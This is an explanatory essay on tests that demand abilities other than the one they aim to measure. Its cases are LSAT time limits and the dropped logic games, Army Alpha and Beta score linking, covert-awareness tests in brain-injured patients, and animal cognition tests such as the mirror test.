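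If the LSAT is supposed to measure reasoning and not speed, the time limit is an access requirement that Beth only partly meets. She has no diagnosis that would entitle her to extra time, but a longer limit for everyone would help her. However, law schools use the score to predict grades, and many of their own exams are rushed too. Verdict raises the possibility that the LSAT predicts grades partly because it rewards speed.

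Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*, report how scores changed when people retook the LSAT. The most common change was a gain of 2 points among those who had an accommodation both times, and 7 points among those who had one only the second time. Most accommodations include extra time, and the 5-point difference is large, at about half a standard deviation.

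Kelly and Morgan note that the lack of an accommodation may have lowered the second group's first scores. But people who do badly through bad luck also have more reason to ask for an accommodation, and they would tend to improve on a second attempt anyway. The figures can't show a differential boost either, because they don't include people without a disability who received extra time, and Beth might have gained 7 points too. An experiment that tested both groups with and without extra time could settle the question.

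### The logic games

Until June 2024, the LSAT contained an analytical reasoning section, which most people called the "logic games". In a typical game, test-takers read rules for seating eight people at a round table, such as who must sit beside or opposite whom, and worked out which arrangements were possible. Most sighted test-takers drew the table and filled in the seats as they went. The drawing recorded their conclusions, which someone who couldn't draw had to remember or record in another way.

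Angelo Binno, a legally blind man from Michigan, said he could not do the necessary diagramming. LSAC already offered blind people a braille version of the test, or a reader and a scribe, according to Yale Daily News. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *MI AG Nessel Recognizes Work of Angelo Binno* (2019) reports that Binno asked to skip the section and LSAC refused. In 2011 he sued the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools and required them to use an admission test. He claimed that a quarter of the LSAT's questions needed spatial reasoning and diagrams, and that his distress over them lowered his score on the rest of the test.

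The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled against him in 2016, mainly because LSAC, not the ABA, writes the test. The majority also called it an exaggeration to say that blind applicants were forced to draw, since the instructions said only that a rough diagram "may be useful". A third judge agreed with the result but wrote that part of the test appeared to discriminate unfairly against blind people. In a separate 2015 case, another court had approved an expert panel's recommendations for accommodating visually impaired people in this section, citing "its reliance on visual-spatial abilities".

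A test-taker who cannot draw a diagram may be at a disadvantage even if the diagram is optional, just as a pupil without a pencil is at a disadvantage in long multiplication. The purpose of the section matters more. LSAC described its target as analytical or deductive reasoning, which would make drawing an access requirement rather than part of the skill being tested. If LSAC had also wanted to measure spatial reasoning, some of the difficulty would have been part of what the section was meant to measure.

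The Supreme Court declined to hear Binno's case (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court lets stand ruling in favor of ABA*). In May 2017 he sued LSAC itself, and Shelesha Taylor, who is also blind, later joined the suit (ABA Journal, *LSAT will change for all would-be lawyers*). In an October 2019 settlement, LSAC agreed to look for further accommodations for the two of them and to spend up to four years developing other ways to assess analytical reasoning.

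In October 2023 LSAC announced that, from August 2024, it would replace the logic games with a second section of logical reasoning, in which test-takers analyse short written arguments. LSAC had not found an accessible form of the games and instead used more of a question type already in the test.

LSAC could instead have excused only blind applicants from the games section. Until 1997, ABA rules let law schools waive the whole LSAT for people physically unable to take it, according to the complaint described in ABA Journal's *After losing LSAT lawsuit against the ABA, legally blind man sues LSAC*. But if only blind applicants had skipped the games, their scores would have been based on different questions from everyone else's. Removing the games for everyone kept a single test, though it covers less.

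### What the figures for all test-takers show

To support the change, LSAC's *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT* gives results for 218,243 test-takers, scored with and without the logic games. The average was 150.82 with them and 150.83 without. Most individual scores changed by one point or less, and the correlation with first-year law school grades changed by less than 0.01.

We can learn almost nothing about blind people from these figures. Suppose 100 of the test-takers were blind, and each gained 10 points when LSAC left out the games. This would raise the overall average by 1,000 / 218,243, or less than 0.005 points. If each had lost 10 points instead, the average would fall by the same amount, and in both cases most people's scores would still have hardly changed.

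Rescoring old answers also can't undo any effect that distress from the games had on Binno's other answers, or bring back applicants whom the section put off. The averages may match closely partly because of the method. LSAC converts the number of right answers to a scale from 120 to 180, and if it set the conversion for the shorter test using these same people, the averages would match regardless of what the games measured. The comparison also used a format with four scored sections, which LSAC dropped in 2020. The format it replaced in 2024 had only three, including the games, so removing the games changed more of the test.

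LSAC says that not all blind test-takers shared the concern about diagrams. This is plausible, because a barrier can affect some members of a group much more than others. But LSAC's statement doesn't show how many blind people the games held back, or by how much.

LSAC could investigate this with its old data by matching blind and sighted test-takers on their scores in the other sections and checking whether the blind test-takers did worse on the logic games. This is the usual method for finding DIF, with the other sections as anchors, and it assumes that braille or a reader makes those sections accessible. A small sample would be enough. If two sections correlate at 0.7, the difference between a person's scores on them has a standard deviation about 0.77 times that of one section. With 50 blind test-takers, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.11 standard deviations,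 so a loss of half a standard deviation would be easy to detect.

### Results since August 2024

Kelly and Morgan report that in the first year of the new format, the average score rose from 152.16 to 152.66 and the standard deviation from 10.62 to 10.96. Scores had already been rising slowly, and the people who take the test differ from year to year. Anna Topczewski, LSAC's director of assessment sciences, denies in *A Look at LSAT Scores Amid Format Changes* (2025) that the test has become easier. People who took the old version and then the new one improved about as much as those who took the same version twice. Test-takers also reported preparing more, including taking 16 percent more full practice exams.

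The comparison of repeat test-takers is fairly good evidence that a score means much the same as before for most people. It doesn't show what a score means for blind people, because Kelly and Morgan give no scores by type of disability. They report that LSAC approved 2,705 requests involving visual impairment in 2024–25, up 17 percent from the year before. Approved requests of all kinds rose by 32 percent, so there is no sign that visually impaired people rushed to take the new test. Most people in this category are probably not blind, since it covers any debilitating loss or distortion of vision. Over seven years, only 0.03 percent of approved requests were for braille, about 50 in all.

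The gap between men's and women's averages grew from 3.0 to 4.0 points in the first year of the new format. Kelly and Morgan caution that their figures are descriptive and can't establish causes. The gap had been widening slowly for several years, and the men who took the test in 2024–25 may have been a stronger group than the previous year's. But the new format could also have helped widen the gap without affecting the overall average. If 60 percent of test-takers lose 0.4 points and the other 40 percent gain 0.6, the average stays the same and the gap between them grows by one point. LSAC could check this by reporting its rescoring separately for men and women.

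No study has yet measured how well the new format predicts grades. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) reports that LSAT scores correlate with first-year grades at 0.42 among enrolled students and at an estimated 0.60 among applicants. But the most recent students in that study started law school in 2024, before anyone could have enrolled with a score from the new test. In LSAC's *Measuring the LSAT's Predictive Validity* (2025), Topczewski expects no change, because she believes both kinds of section measure the same reasoning skills.

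LSAC usually reports in January, so the first results that include the new format should appear in early 2027. Even these will mostly reflect the old format, because the study combines three years of entering classes and more than a third of the applicants in the first year after the change had taken the LSAT before it. People with new-format scores may make up only about a fifth of the data.

### What is lost for everyone else

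Some critics object that LSAC threw away useful information about all applicants to remove a barrier for a few. Above the Law quotes Tim Rosenberger of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, who argues that the logic games tested tenacity as well as aptitude because people can learn to solve them. The site's Joe Patrice replies that Rosenberger offers no evidence that the games predicted success, and that applicants could master the format with a few weeks of practice. If so, the score partly reflected how much time a person had to practise. ABA Journal's *LSAT scraps 'logic games' section, adds more logical reasoning* quotes Steven Freedman, an admissions dean, who thinks logical reasoning questions are closer to what law schools teach.

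LSAC's reply is that prediction hardly changed. This is relevant to admissions, but it doesn't show that the games measured the same skill as the remaining sections. Suppose a test has k sections with equal spread, each of which correlates at r with grades and at ρ with every other section. The correlation of the total score with grades is then

kr / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

If r is 0.36 and ρ is 0.7, a test with four sections correlates at 0.409 with grades, and one with three at 0.402. Dropping a section lowers the correlation by less than 0.01, even though that section predicts grades as well as the others and partly measures something of its own. If total scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 60 percent of people's scores would change by a point or less after rounding. So we would expect figures like LSAC's even if the games tested a partly separate skill.

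The loss is probably small for a law school that wants to forecast grades, and it seems reasonable to accept it in order to remove a barrier that may have been severe for some blind applicants. The loss is greater for anyone who wants to know how well people draw conclusions from a fixed set of rules, because the games tested this skill more directly than the remaining sections do. Someone who is unusually good at it but average at analysing arguments now has less opportunity to show it.

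## Giving one group a different test and linking the scores

LSAC kept one test for everybody by removing a section that some applicants could not do. When no version of a test suits everyone, the examiner has to give the excluded group a different one. For example, adults who can't read might solve picture puzzles while the readers do written problems. But scoring 12 points on the puzzles may take more or less ability than scoring 12 on the problems. Linking puts scores from different tests on a common scale, which requires some evidence of how the tests relate.

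### Alpha and Beta

In 1917 and 1918, psychologists in the US Army developed two intelligence tests that examiners could give to hundreds of drafted men at once. Army Alpha was for men who could read English, and its eight parts included arithmetic, synonyms and sentences with the words out of order. Army Beta was for men who were illiterate or knew only another language. Its seven parts included tracing a path through a maze, counting the cubes in a drawing and adding the missing parts of pictures. Examiners gave the instructions mostly in mime. *A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923) describes how an examiner pointed to a drawing of a hand with a missing finger and said "Fix it", and an assistant then drew the finger on the blackboard.

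Camps had different rules for who took which test. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that examiners usually asked whether a man could read a newspaper and write a letter home, and that some camps also required a certain number of years at school. About 30 percent of the men tested in 1918 took Beta. Men who did very badly on Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and men who did very badly on Beta were supposed to see a psychologist individually. The camps lacked the space and staff to do this for everyone, so some men who could barely read English probably kept a very low Alpha score.

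The psychologists had at first allowed more time for Beta, but literate men who took both tests did better on Beta than on Alpha. The psychologists then shortened Beta's time limits, which made the two tests more comparable for men who could read.

To compare whole groups, the army's analysts built a "combined scale" from the scores of 1,047 white recruits, all born in English-speaking countries, who had taken both Alpha and Beta. Of these, 653 had also taken the Stanford–Binet, an individual intelligence test. The analysts recorded where men with a given Beta score fell on the combined scale, and assumed that everyone else with that score would be distributed in the same way. For example, if 20 percent of the 1,047 recruits who scored 50 to 54 on Beta fell between 13 and 14 on the combined scale, the analysts would place 20 percent of all recruits with those Beta scores in that interval.

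A man who couldn't read English would have scored close to zero on Alpha whatever his ability, so the link between the scores had to come from men who could take both tests. The analysts then applied it to men who could take only Beta. This was correct only if a Beta score meant the same for a farm labourer who had never held a pencil as for a clerk. An error in the link would affect the two groups unequally, because Beta supplied the scores of 25 percent of the white recruits in the army's sample and 61 percent of the Black recruits. If the link placed men who took Beta one point too low, it would lower the white average by 0.25 points and the Black average by 0.61, adding 0.36 points to any gap between them.

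The conversion would have been wrong for some groups even if Beta had been perfectly invariant. As in the example of college grades, the best estimate of a person's trait from a given score depends on the average of that person's group. Tables made from the 1,047 men would therefore pull every other group's average towards the average of those men. In a book with eugenic aims, Brigham used the scale to rank races and immigrants from different countries by intelligence, though the link was far too weak to support such rankings.

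### Gould's objections to Beta

The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked Beta in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He argued, in effect, that Beta had replaced the requirement to read with several others. Men had to know that a phonograph has a horn and how many legs a crab has, write numerals, and follow gestures that Gould thought must have left most of them confused or frightened. The time limits were so short that most of the 53 Harvard students he tested failed to finish three of the seven parts. He concluded that Beta could not have measured intelligence at all.

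Warne and colleagues checked these claims against the army's own reports and gave Beta to 205 students at an American university with open enrolment. They disclosed that they had a low opinion of Gould's book, and registered most of their analyses in advance to limit the influence of that opinion. Most of their students failed to finish the same three parts as most of Gould's. But an unfinished test can still distinguish between people, and the army's records show that Beta did. Recruits' Beta scores correlated at 0.81 with Alpha and 0.73 with the Stanford–Binet. Beta's seven parts correlated with each other, and a model with a single factor fitted the recruits' scores about as well as one with a separate factor for the parts that used written numbers.

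This is good evidence against Gould's claim that Beta measured nothing worth calling intelligence. It is weaker evidence that Beta worked equally well for men who could read and men who couldn't. The students were used to pencils, numerals and tests, so we can't infer much from their results about men who weren't. A single factor among the recruits doesn't prove that Beta worked equally well for both groups, because it would also appear if unfamiliarity with paper tests had made all seven parts harder for some men.

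Gould also pointed to the many zeros on some parts as a sign that men had not understood the instructions. Warne and colleagues reply that the share of zeros ranged from 0.6 to 9.7 percent, with an average of about 5 percent. However, these figures come from men who could read well enough to take Alpha. Total scores are probably more relevant for the men Beta was meant for, and only 2.6 percent of those who took Beta scored below 5 out of 118. The army's psychologists knew that a zero might mean either low ability or a failure to understand the task, which was one reason they tested men with such scores individually.

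The best evidence on language comes from comparing men with similar schooling. Among white recruits who had left school after the fourth grade, those born abroad scored slightly higher on Beta than those born in the United States. Among those who had left after the eighth grade, the foreign-born men scored 1.9 points lower, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A large language barrier would probably have produced a larger gap. But men with the same schooling did not necessarily have the same ability, and these figures leave out men who had hardly been to school.

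Warne and colleagues concede that differences in how camps selected men make some comparisons, including those between Alpha and Beta, "shaky at best". Their defence of Beta as a rough test is fairly convincing, but it doesn't extend to the combined scale.

### What can connect two tests

The army linked its tests through people who took both. A second design uses random samples, and a third uses shared items. To compare the designs, suppose an examiner has a written arithmetic test and a spoken one, each with twenty problems. Readers average 12 on the written test, and non-readers average 11 on the spoken one.

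In a common-person design, the examiner gives both tests to the same people, say 50 readers. If they average 12 on the written test and 14 on the spoken one, the spoken test is two points easier for readers. The non-readers' score of 11 on the spoken test then corresponds to 9 on the written test, so they appear to be three points behind. This assumes that the spoken test is easier by the same amount for non-readers. It may not be, because a market trader who cannot read is used to calculating in her head, and many readers are not.

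Examiners often use bilingual people to link versions of a test in two languages, which raises the same problem. Suppose the English and Spanish versions are equally hard for people reading their first language. Bilinguals who went to school in English might score two points lower on the Spanish version because they read Spanish less well. The examiner would conclude that the Spanish version is harder and wrongly add two points to the score of everyone who took it.

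In an equivalent-samples design, each person takes only one test. The examiner randomly divides a large group of readers in half, gives one half the written test and the other the spoken test, and treats the difference in average scores as the difference between the tests. This avoids practice effects but needs many more people. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the two tests correlate at 0.8, giving both tests to 50 people estimates the difference slightly more precisely than giving one test each to 400 people. The design still needs the same assumption about non-readers, because everyone in the sample has to be able to read.

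With common items, the examiner includes the same five spoken problems in both tests as the anchor. Both groups answer them, so the excluded group supplies some of the evidence for the link, but the examiner has to assume that the problems work the same way in both groups. Alpha and Beta had no items in common, so the army could not make this check.

If the two groups share neither items nor people, and no random samples connect the tests, the scores alone cannot place them on one scale. On a simple model, a group's average score is its average ability minus the difficulty of its test, both measured in points. The gap between the readers' 12 and the non-readers' 11 is then

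1 = (readers' ability − non-readers' ability) − (difficulty of written test − difficulty of spoken test)

There are two unknown differences and only one equation. Each row of this table fits the scores perfectly:

| Added assumption | Resulting difference in ability |
|---|---|
| The tests are equally hard | Readers are 1 point ahead |
| The spoken test is 2 points easier | Readers are 3 points ahead |
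| The spoken test is 3 points harder | Non-readers are 2 points ahead |
| The groups are equally able | None; the spoken test must be 1 point harder |

As with the anchor problem, testing more people would not help.

A common solution is to compare each test-taker with the average of their own group. Someone one standard deviation above the non-readers' average then counts as equal to someone one standard deviation above the readers' average. This can be a sensible way to find the best people in each group. But it treats the two groups' averages as equal by definition, so it can't show whether one group is better at arithmetic.

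A link can also be right on average but too imprecise for comparing individuals. Alpha and Beta correlated at 0.81, which is high for two such different tests, but predictions of a man's Alpha score from his Beta score would typically be off by almost 0.6 standard deviations.

### Asking patients to imagine an action

Doctors face a similar problem with patients whose brain injuries may have left them unable to move. They test for awareness at the bedside by giving commands such as "show me two fingers" and watching for a response. The target ability is understanding a command and deliberately following it. Movement is an access requirement, so a patient who understands everything but cannot move or speak will fail.

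The substitute test asks the patient to imagine an action while a machine records brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) recounts a 2006 case in which researchers asked a patient diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. Her brain activity looked the same as that of healthy volunteers. Doctors call it cognitive motor dissociation when a patient responds on such a test but not to commands at the bedside.

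The substitute test also has requirements that some patients cannot meet. Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen (2019), in *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, point out that patients must hear and understand the command, want to take part, pay attention and remember what to do for long enough. Deafness, a foreign language, pain or delirium can prevent this. Rohaut and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as strong evidence of consciousness, but do not treat a negative result as evidence against it.

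Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) assembled the largest set of results, from 353 adults at six centres, in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) responded to commands on fMRI or EEG. Of the 112 who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38 percent) did. In small studies of healthy people, the centres' methods had detected responses in 70 to 100 percent of participants.

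The 112 patients are the common persons, since they could take both tests. Their results show that the link is weak. Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons why the substitute missed so many of them. Imagining an action repeatedly for minutes may take more memory and concentration than moving a hand once. The centres had also chosen strict criteria to avoid false positives. Patients' alertness also varies, and the two tests could be up to a week apart.

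Bodien and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two tests agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The bedside result and the combined fMRI or EEG result matched for 224 of the 353 patients, or 63.5 percent. Two unrelated tests with these pass rates would match for 57.6 percent, so kappa is (63.5 − 57.6) / (100 − 57.6), or about 0.14. Some disagreement is expected, because the substitute is meant to find patients whom the bedside test misses. It is more worrying that fMRI and EEG had a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.04, since neither requires movement. Patients may have taken the two tests at different moments, or the tests may not measure the same thing.

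### Positive results when nobody gave a command

Healthy volunteers can show whether a method detects people who follow commands, but not how often it gives a positive result for people who don't. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, tested this for 11 published EEG analyses, ten of which look for responses to commands. They used routine clinical EEG recordings from 974 patients who had not been asked to do anything. They ran each analysis as if someone had given commands at set times, so any positive result was false.

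Three of the ten analyses gave positive results for 23.3, 22.2 and 13.8 percent of patients, and the other seven for 0 to 6.9 percent. The results were similar in 730 new patients. In patients who had been in a coma for about a day after cardiac arrest, the same three analyses gave positive results for 12 to 27 percent.

The analysis with the 13.8 percent rate, which Guger and colleagues published in 2018, makes ten predictions of which stimulus the patient is attending to. Each has a one-in-eight chance of being right by luck. A patient counts as positive if more than 23 percent of the predictions are right, so at least three of the ten. Someone who ignores the task has about a 12 percent chance of reaching three. The published rule also allows a second attempt, which raised the share of positive patients to 24.5 percent. After seven attempts, the share was 63 percent.

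The analysis with the 22.2 percent rate searches through many settings and moments for the best result, and the best of many results is often good by chance. It was originally designed to choose patients for training with a brain–computer interface, where a false positive does less harm than in a diagnosis. The analysis with the highest rate, which Goldfine and colleagues published in 2011, wrongly treats several estimates from the same command period as independent, so it underestimates random variation. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the rate in new patients fell from 22.9 to 0.8 percent, and the analysis still detected a response in 93 percent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting.

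These rates don't measure how often doctors wrongly diagnose awareness. The recordings contained no commands, whereas an unaware patient in a real test hears a voice, which might affect the EEG. The results also depend on how a programmer fills in details that the original papers leave out. On one set of recordings, the first version of the 22.2 percent analysis gave positive results for 26.5 percent, while a second version written from the same publication gave positive results for 96 percent.

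Patients' later recovery suggests that not all positive results are due to chance. Hawkins reports a study by Claassen and colleagues of intensive care patients who did not respond at the bedside. Those with a positive EEG were more than four times as likely as the others to be functionally independent a year later. Claassen's analysis was also among the seven with low rates in the re-run.

### Correcting the count

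The 25 percent among unresponsive patients could be too low because the test misses people, or too high because it gives false positives. If an examiner knows both error rates, a standard formula corrects for them. Let π be the true share of patients who can follow commands, s the sensitivity (the share of these whom the test detects) and f the false-positive rate among the rest. The share of positive results is then

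p = πs + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is 60/241. The only figure for s from brain-injured patients known to follow commands is 43/112. The table shows the result for several values of f, and what a positive or negative test result would then mean for a single patient.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Share of the 241 able to follow commands | Probability of being able after a positive result | After a negative result |
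|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% | 53% |
| 5% | 60% | 92% | 49% |
| 14% | 45% | 69% | 37% |
| 23% | 12% | 19% | 10% |

In the first row, about 156 of the 241 patients could follow commands, although only 60 tested positive. A patient who tested negative would more likely than not be able to follow commands. In the last row, most of the 60 positive results would be false.

These figures are only an illustration. The rates of 14 and 23 percent come from particular EEG analyses in other patients, and many of the 241 had fMRI instead of or as well as EEG. Bodien and colleagues designed their criteria to keep false positives rare, so the first two rows are probably closer to the truth than the last. But they cite Goldfine's 2011 paper among the EEG methods that their centres had tried on healthy people, so the false positive rate was not certain to be negligible. The sensitivity estimate is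 also imprecise because it comes from only 112 patients. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 47 percent, which alone would move the 65 percent in the first row to anywhere between 85 and 53 percent.

### Applying the 38 percent to patients who cannot move

The correction takes the sensitivity from patients who respond at the bedside and applies it to patients who don't. It assumes that

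P(positive | able to follow commands, responds at bedside) = P(positive | able to follow commands, does not respond)

This is an assumption of measurement invariance between the two groups, and the army made a similar one when it applied its link to men who could take only Beta.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Patients who don't respond at the bedside may have more severe injuries and find it harder to concentrate for several minutes. If the test detects only 30 percent of those who can follow commands, the corrected share is 83 percent instead of 65, assuming no false positives. But some of these patients may have damage mainly to the pathways that control movement, and think more clearly than patients who can barely squeeze a hand. If the test detects 70 percent of those who can follow commands, as it did in the least successful of the studies of healthy people, the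 corrected share is 36 percent.

Bodien and colleagues' figures suggest that sensitivity does vary among patients who can follow commands. Among those who did so at the bedside, fMRI or EEG detected 30 of 68 with a traumatic brain injury (44 percent) but only 1 of 12 whose brain had lacked oxygen, for instance after cardiac arrest (8 percent). The second figure is very uncertain, but it matters because patients with oxygen-related injuries made up 19 percent of the unresponsive group and only 11 percent of the responsive one. Among the unresponsive patients with these injuries, 4 of 45 (9 percent) had a positive result. Applying the formula to them alone gives an impossible 107 percent.

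The method of testing makes a difference too. This table again assumes no false positives:

| Method | Positive, no response at bedside | Positive, response at bedside | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 58% |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) | 60% |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) | 78% |

Some of the spread is due to chance, and the centres did not assign patients to methods at random. Using two tests also gives two opportunities for a false positive, which may have raised the figure in the last row.

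No study of patients who respond at the bedside can establish the test's sensitivity for those who don't. Researchers can get some direct evidence by asking patients who later recover what they remember. Hawkins describes a small study in which three patients showed no response on fMRI. One of them later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it. With enough such reports, researchers could estimate how often the test misses patients who are trying. The estimate would cover only patients who recover and remember, and they may differ from the rest.

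## Comparing species that perceive, handle and want different things

An animal that fails a test cannot report afterwards that it understood the task, as a recovered patient can, so researchers need another way to find out whether it could take the test at all. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, name three preconditions for a valid comparison between species. Each animal must be able to perceive the apparatus and tell the stimuli apart, have the motor skills to handle the apparatus easily, and be motivated enough to take part and pay attention. Writers on animals often call these access requirements contextual variables.

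Small shortfalls compound because an animal has to meet all three preconditions at once. Suppose two equally able species solve a problem 90 percent of the time when the preconditions hold, and never otherwise. If each precondition holds independently on 95 percent of trials for the first species and 80 percent for the second, the first will solve the problem on 0.9 × 0.95³, or 77 percent, of trials and the second on 0.9 × 0.8³, or 46 percent. Their scores then differ by 31 points, although neither species has an obvious handicap.

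### Why an identical task can be a different test

Most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind, while most females see red and green as different colours. Suppose a researcher always hides food under a red cup and never under an equally bright green one. A female who sees the difference can learn the rule and choose correctly nine times out of ten. A colour-blind male can't tell the cups apart, so he will be right about half the time, however quickly he learns. The test therefore measures learning only in animals that can tell the cups apart. Schubiger and colleagues report that researchers avoid this problem by using yellow and blue stimuli, or black and white ones.

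Researchers sometimes have to test species under different conditions to make the test equivalent. Most monkeys and apes are active by day, but mouse lemurs are active at night, so researchers have tested them under infrared light.

An animal may also have the necessary skill but be unable to use it in the way the task demands. The primatologist Frans de Waal told Mirsky (2016) in *Different Minds* that elephants refuse to pick up a stick to reach food, because holding it in the trunk interferes with smelling the food. But they will push a box under food that hangs too high and stand on it. Elephants tested only with sticks would therefore appear unable to use tools.

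De Waal illustrates a motivational barrier with a task in which monkeys and two young chimpanzees had to tell objects apart by touch. The monkeys kept working for 100 or 200 trials, while the chimpanzees did 10 or 20 well and then wanted to play. In an invented example, a chimpanzee that gets 95 percent of the first 20 trials right and 55 percent of the next 180 scores 59 percent overall, far below a monkey that scores a steady 90. De Waal speculates that the chimpanzees lost interest because they were more intelligent. Whatever the reason, their early trials are good evidence that they could do the task.

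Schubiger and colleagues conclude that non-cognitive factors like these are a minor source of error if researchers acknowledge and control them, although they note that some other researchers think such problems may make meaningful comparisons between species impossible. Their conclusion may hold for well-designed studies. But they also report that psychologists have rarely checked whether tests for animals measure what they are supposed to, so in most cases nobody knows how large the error is.

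### Gibbons and strings

In a common test of problem-solving, several strings lie in front of an animal, which should pull the one tied to food if it understands the arrangement. According to de Waal, gibbons did nothing in this test, and researchers declared them less intelligent than other primates.

In the 1960s Benjamin Beck suspected that gibbons did poorly on tests with strings because of their hands. A gibbon's hand works like a hook, which is excellent for swinging from branch to branch but poor at picking up something thin from a flat surface. Beck raised the strings so that gibbons could grab them, to about shoulder height according to de Waal's 2016 book, and published the results in 1967. De Waal says the gibbons then did as well as other primates.

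The original failure was therefore no evidence of low intelligence. It is less certain whether Beck's gibbons understood the strings. Kopsch and Geissmann (2023), in *A cooperation experiment with white-handed gibbons (Hylobates lar)*, point out that the gibbons solved all his rope-pulling tasks but, by Beck's own report, also repeatedly pulled ropes with no food attached. Pulling may have become a habit because it often brought food. A choice between two strings is more informative than a single string, because an animal that chooses at random will be right on at least 15 of 20 trials only about 2 percent of the time.

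According to the retelling in Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*, the gibbons' original task was to draw in a banana with a thin stick. Gibbons can use a similar tool if the task suits them. In *Object manipulation to obtain a food reward in hoolock gibbons, Bunopithecus hoolock*, Cunningham, Anderson and Mootnick gave hoolock gibbons a rake-like object without training them to use it. The gibbons pulled in food with it in less than 90 seconds the first time they saw it.

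Kopsch and Geissmann's own experiment, with a family of white-handed gibbons in a Swedish wildlife park, shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. Three of the animals learned to pull a rope for food and did so on more than 90 percent of trials. When they next had to pull two rope ends at once, the adult male failed on all 157 of his trials, and the two young females succeeded on only 14 and 32 percent of theirs. In the final test, the two ends were 149 centimetres apart, so two gibbons had to pull at the same time. In 66 sessions of 75 minutes, the three gibbons pulled a rope 141 times, about once every 35 minutes, and never together. Two gibbons sat at the apparatus at the same time on only four occasions.

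Kopsch and Geissmann can't say whether the gibbons lacked motivation or did not understand the task. The apparatus may also have been too complicated. The gibbons' interest fell sharply once pulling a single rope no longer produced food, but this would happen whether they were easily bored or didn't know what else to do.

Mixing in some easy trials with a single rope would measure motivation better. If the gibbons still pulled promptly on those, boredom would be a poor explanation for their failure on the others. Schubiger and colleagues describe a similar check in a memory test for marmosets, in which researchers gave the easiest version, with no delay, before and after the harder ones. The marmosets did better than chance both times but worse at the end, so some of their errors probably came from declining motivation and not poor memory.

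### The mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror mark test in 1970. He let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, anaesthetised them, and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. After they woke, they touched the marks far more often when they could see themselves in the mirror. Gallup concluded that they recognised themselves.

The mirror test is meant to measure self-recognition, but to pass it an animal must also see well enough to notice the mark, be willing to look in the mirror, be able to reach the mark, and care that it is there. Many animals are often covered in mud or dust and may have no reason to investigate another patch of colour.

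A 2022 study by Masanori Kohda and colleagues, *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, shows how much the choice of mark can affect the result. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish. All 14 fish with a brown mark on the throat, which looks rather like a parasite, scraped their throats when they had a mirror but not without one. Blue and green marks produced no scraping. A researcher who had used only blue marks would have concluded that the species fails the test. Whether passing the test shows that a fish has a concept of itself is a separate question, which is still disputed.

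The results for gibbons conflict. Kopsch and Geissmann cite two studies that found evidence of self-recognition and three that found evidence against it. One of the three, *The evolution of primate visual self-recognition* (2009) by Suddendorf and Collier-Baker, addressed the objection that gibbons might not care about marks. The gibbons were eager to remove marks they could see on their own limbs and on the mirror, but did not use the mirror to find marks on their heads, so lack of interest probably doesn't explain their failure.

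Upbringing seems to matter too. In studies that Schubiger and colleagues review, chimpanzees and gorillas that grew up in enriched conditions were more willing to take part in mirror tests and did better on them. A result from a few zoo animals may therefore reflect conditions at the zoo as much as traits of the species.

Dogs don't pass the mirror test, but they rely more on smell and less on sight than apes do. In *Smelling themselves* (2017), Alexandra Horowitz therefore replaced the mirror with containers of scent. Dogs sniffed their own scent for longer when she added another smell to it. In a second experiment, they spent longer on this mixture than on the added smell alone, so the novelty of that smell didn't fully explain their interest.

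The scent version removes the visual barrier, but it may also change what the test measures. A chimpanzee that touches its eyebrow has used its reflection to learn something about its own body, whereas a dog that lingers over a container may only have noticed a change in a familiar smell, as it might with its bed. In human testing terms, the scent version could be an accommodation if the test is meant to measure the ability to tell oneself from others, but it is a modification if the test is meant to measure the ability to learn about one's own body from a reflection.

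### Varying the suspected barrier

M. E. Bitterman, an American psychologist who compared learning in fish, rats and other animals, thought it hopeless to try to equalise conditions between species. Nobody knows how many hours without food make a fish as hungry as a rat. In *Phyletic differences in learning* (1965), he proposed "control by systematic variation" instead. If someone suspects that the fish did badly because they were not hungry enough, the researcher can test them at several levels of hunger. If the suspicion is right, the fish should do well at some level.

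The table gives invented results for the percentage of correct choices. The last two columns show two ways the experiment could turn out.

| Hours without food | Rats | Fish, if hunger is the barrier | Fish, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 85 | 60 | 52 |
| 24 | 90 | 75 | 55 |
| 48 | 85 | 88 | 54 |

In the third column, the fish catch up with the rats after two days without food, so the difference at shorter intervals came from motivation. In the fourth, the fish do not perform nearly as well as the rats at any level of hunger, so hunger cannot explain the gap. The researcher can draw either conclusion without knowing which level of food deprivation in fish corresponds to 12 hours in rats.

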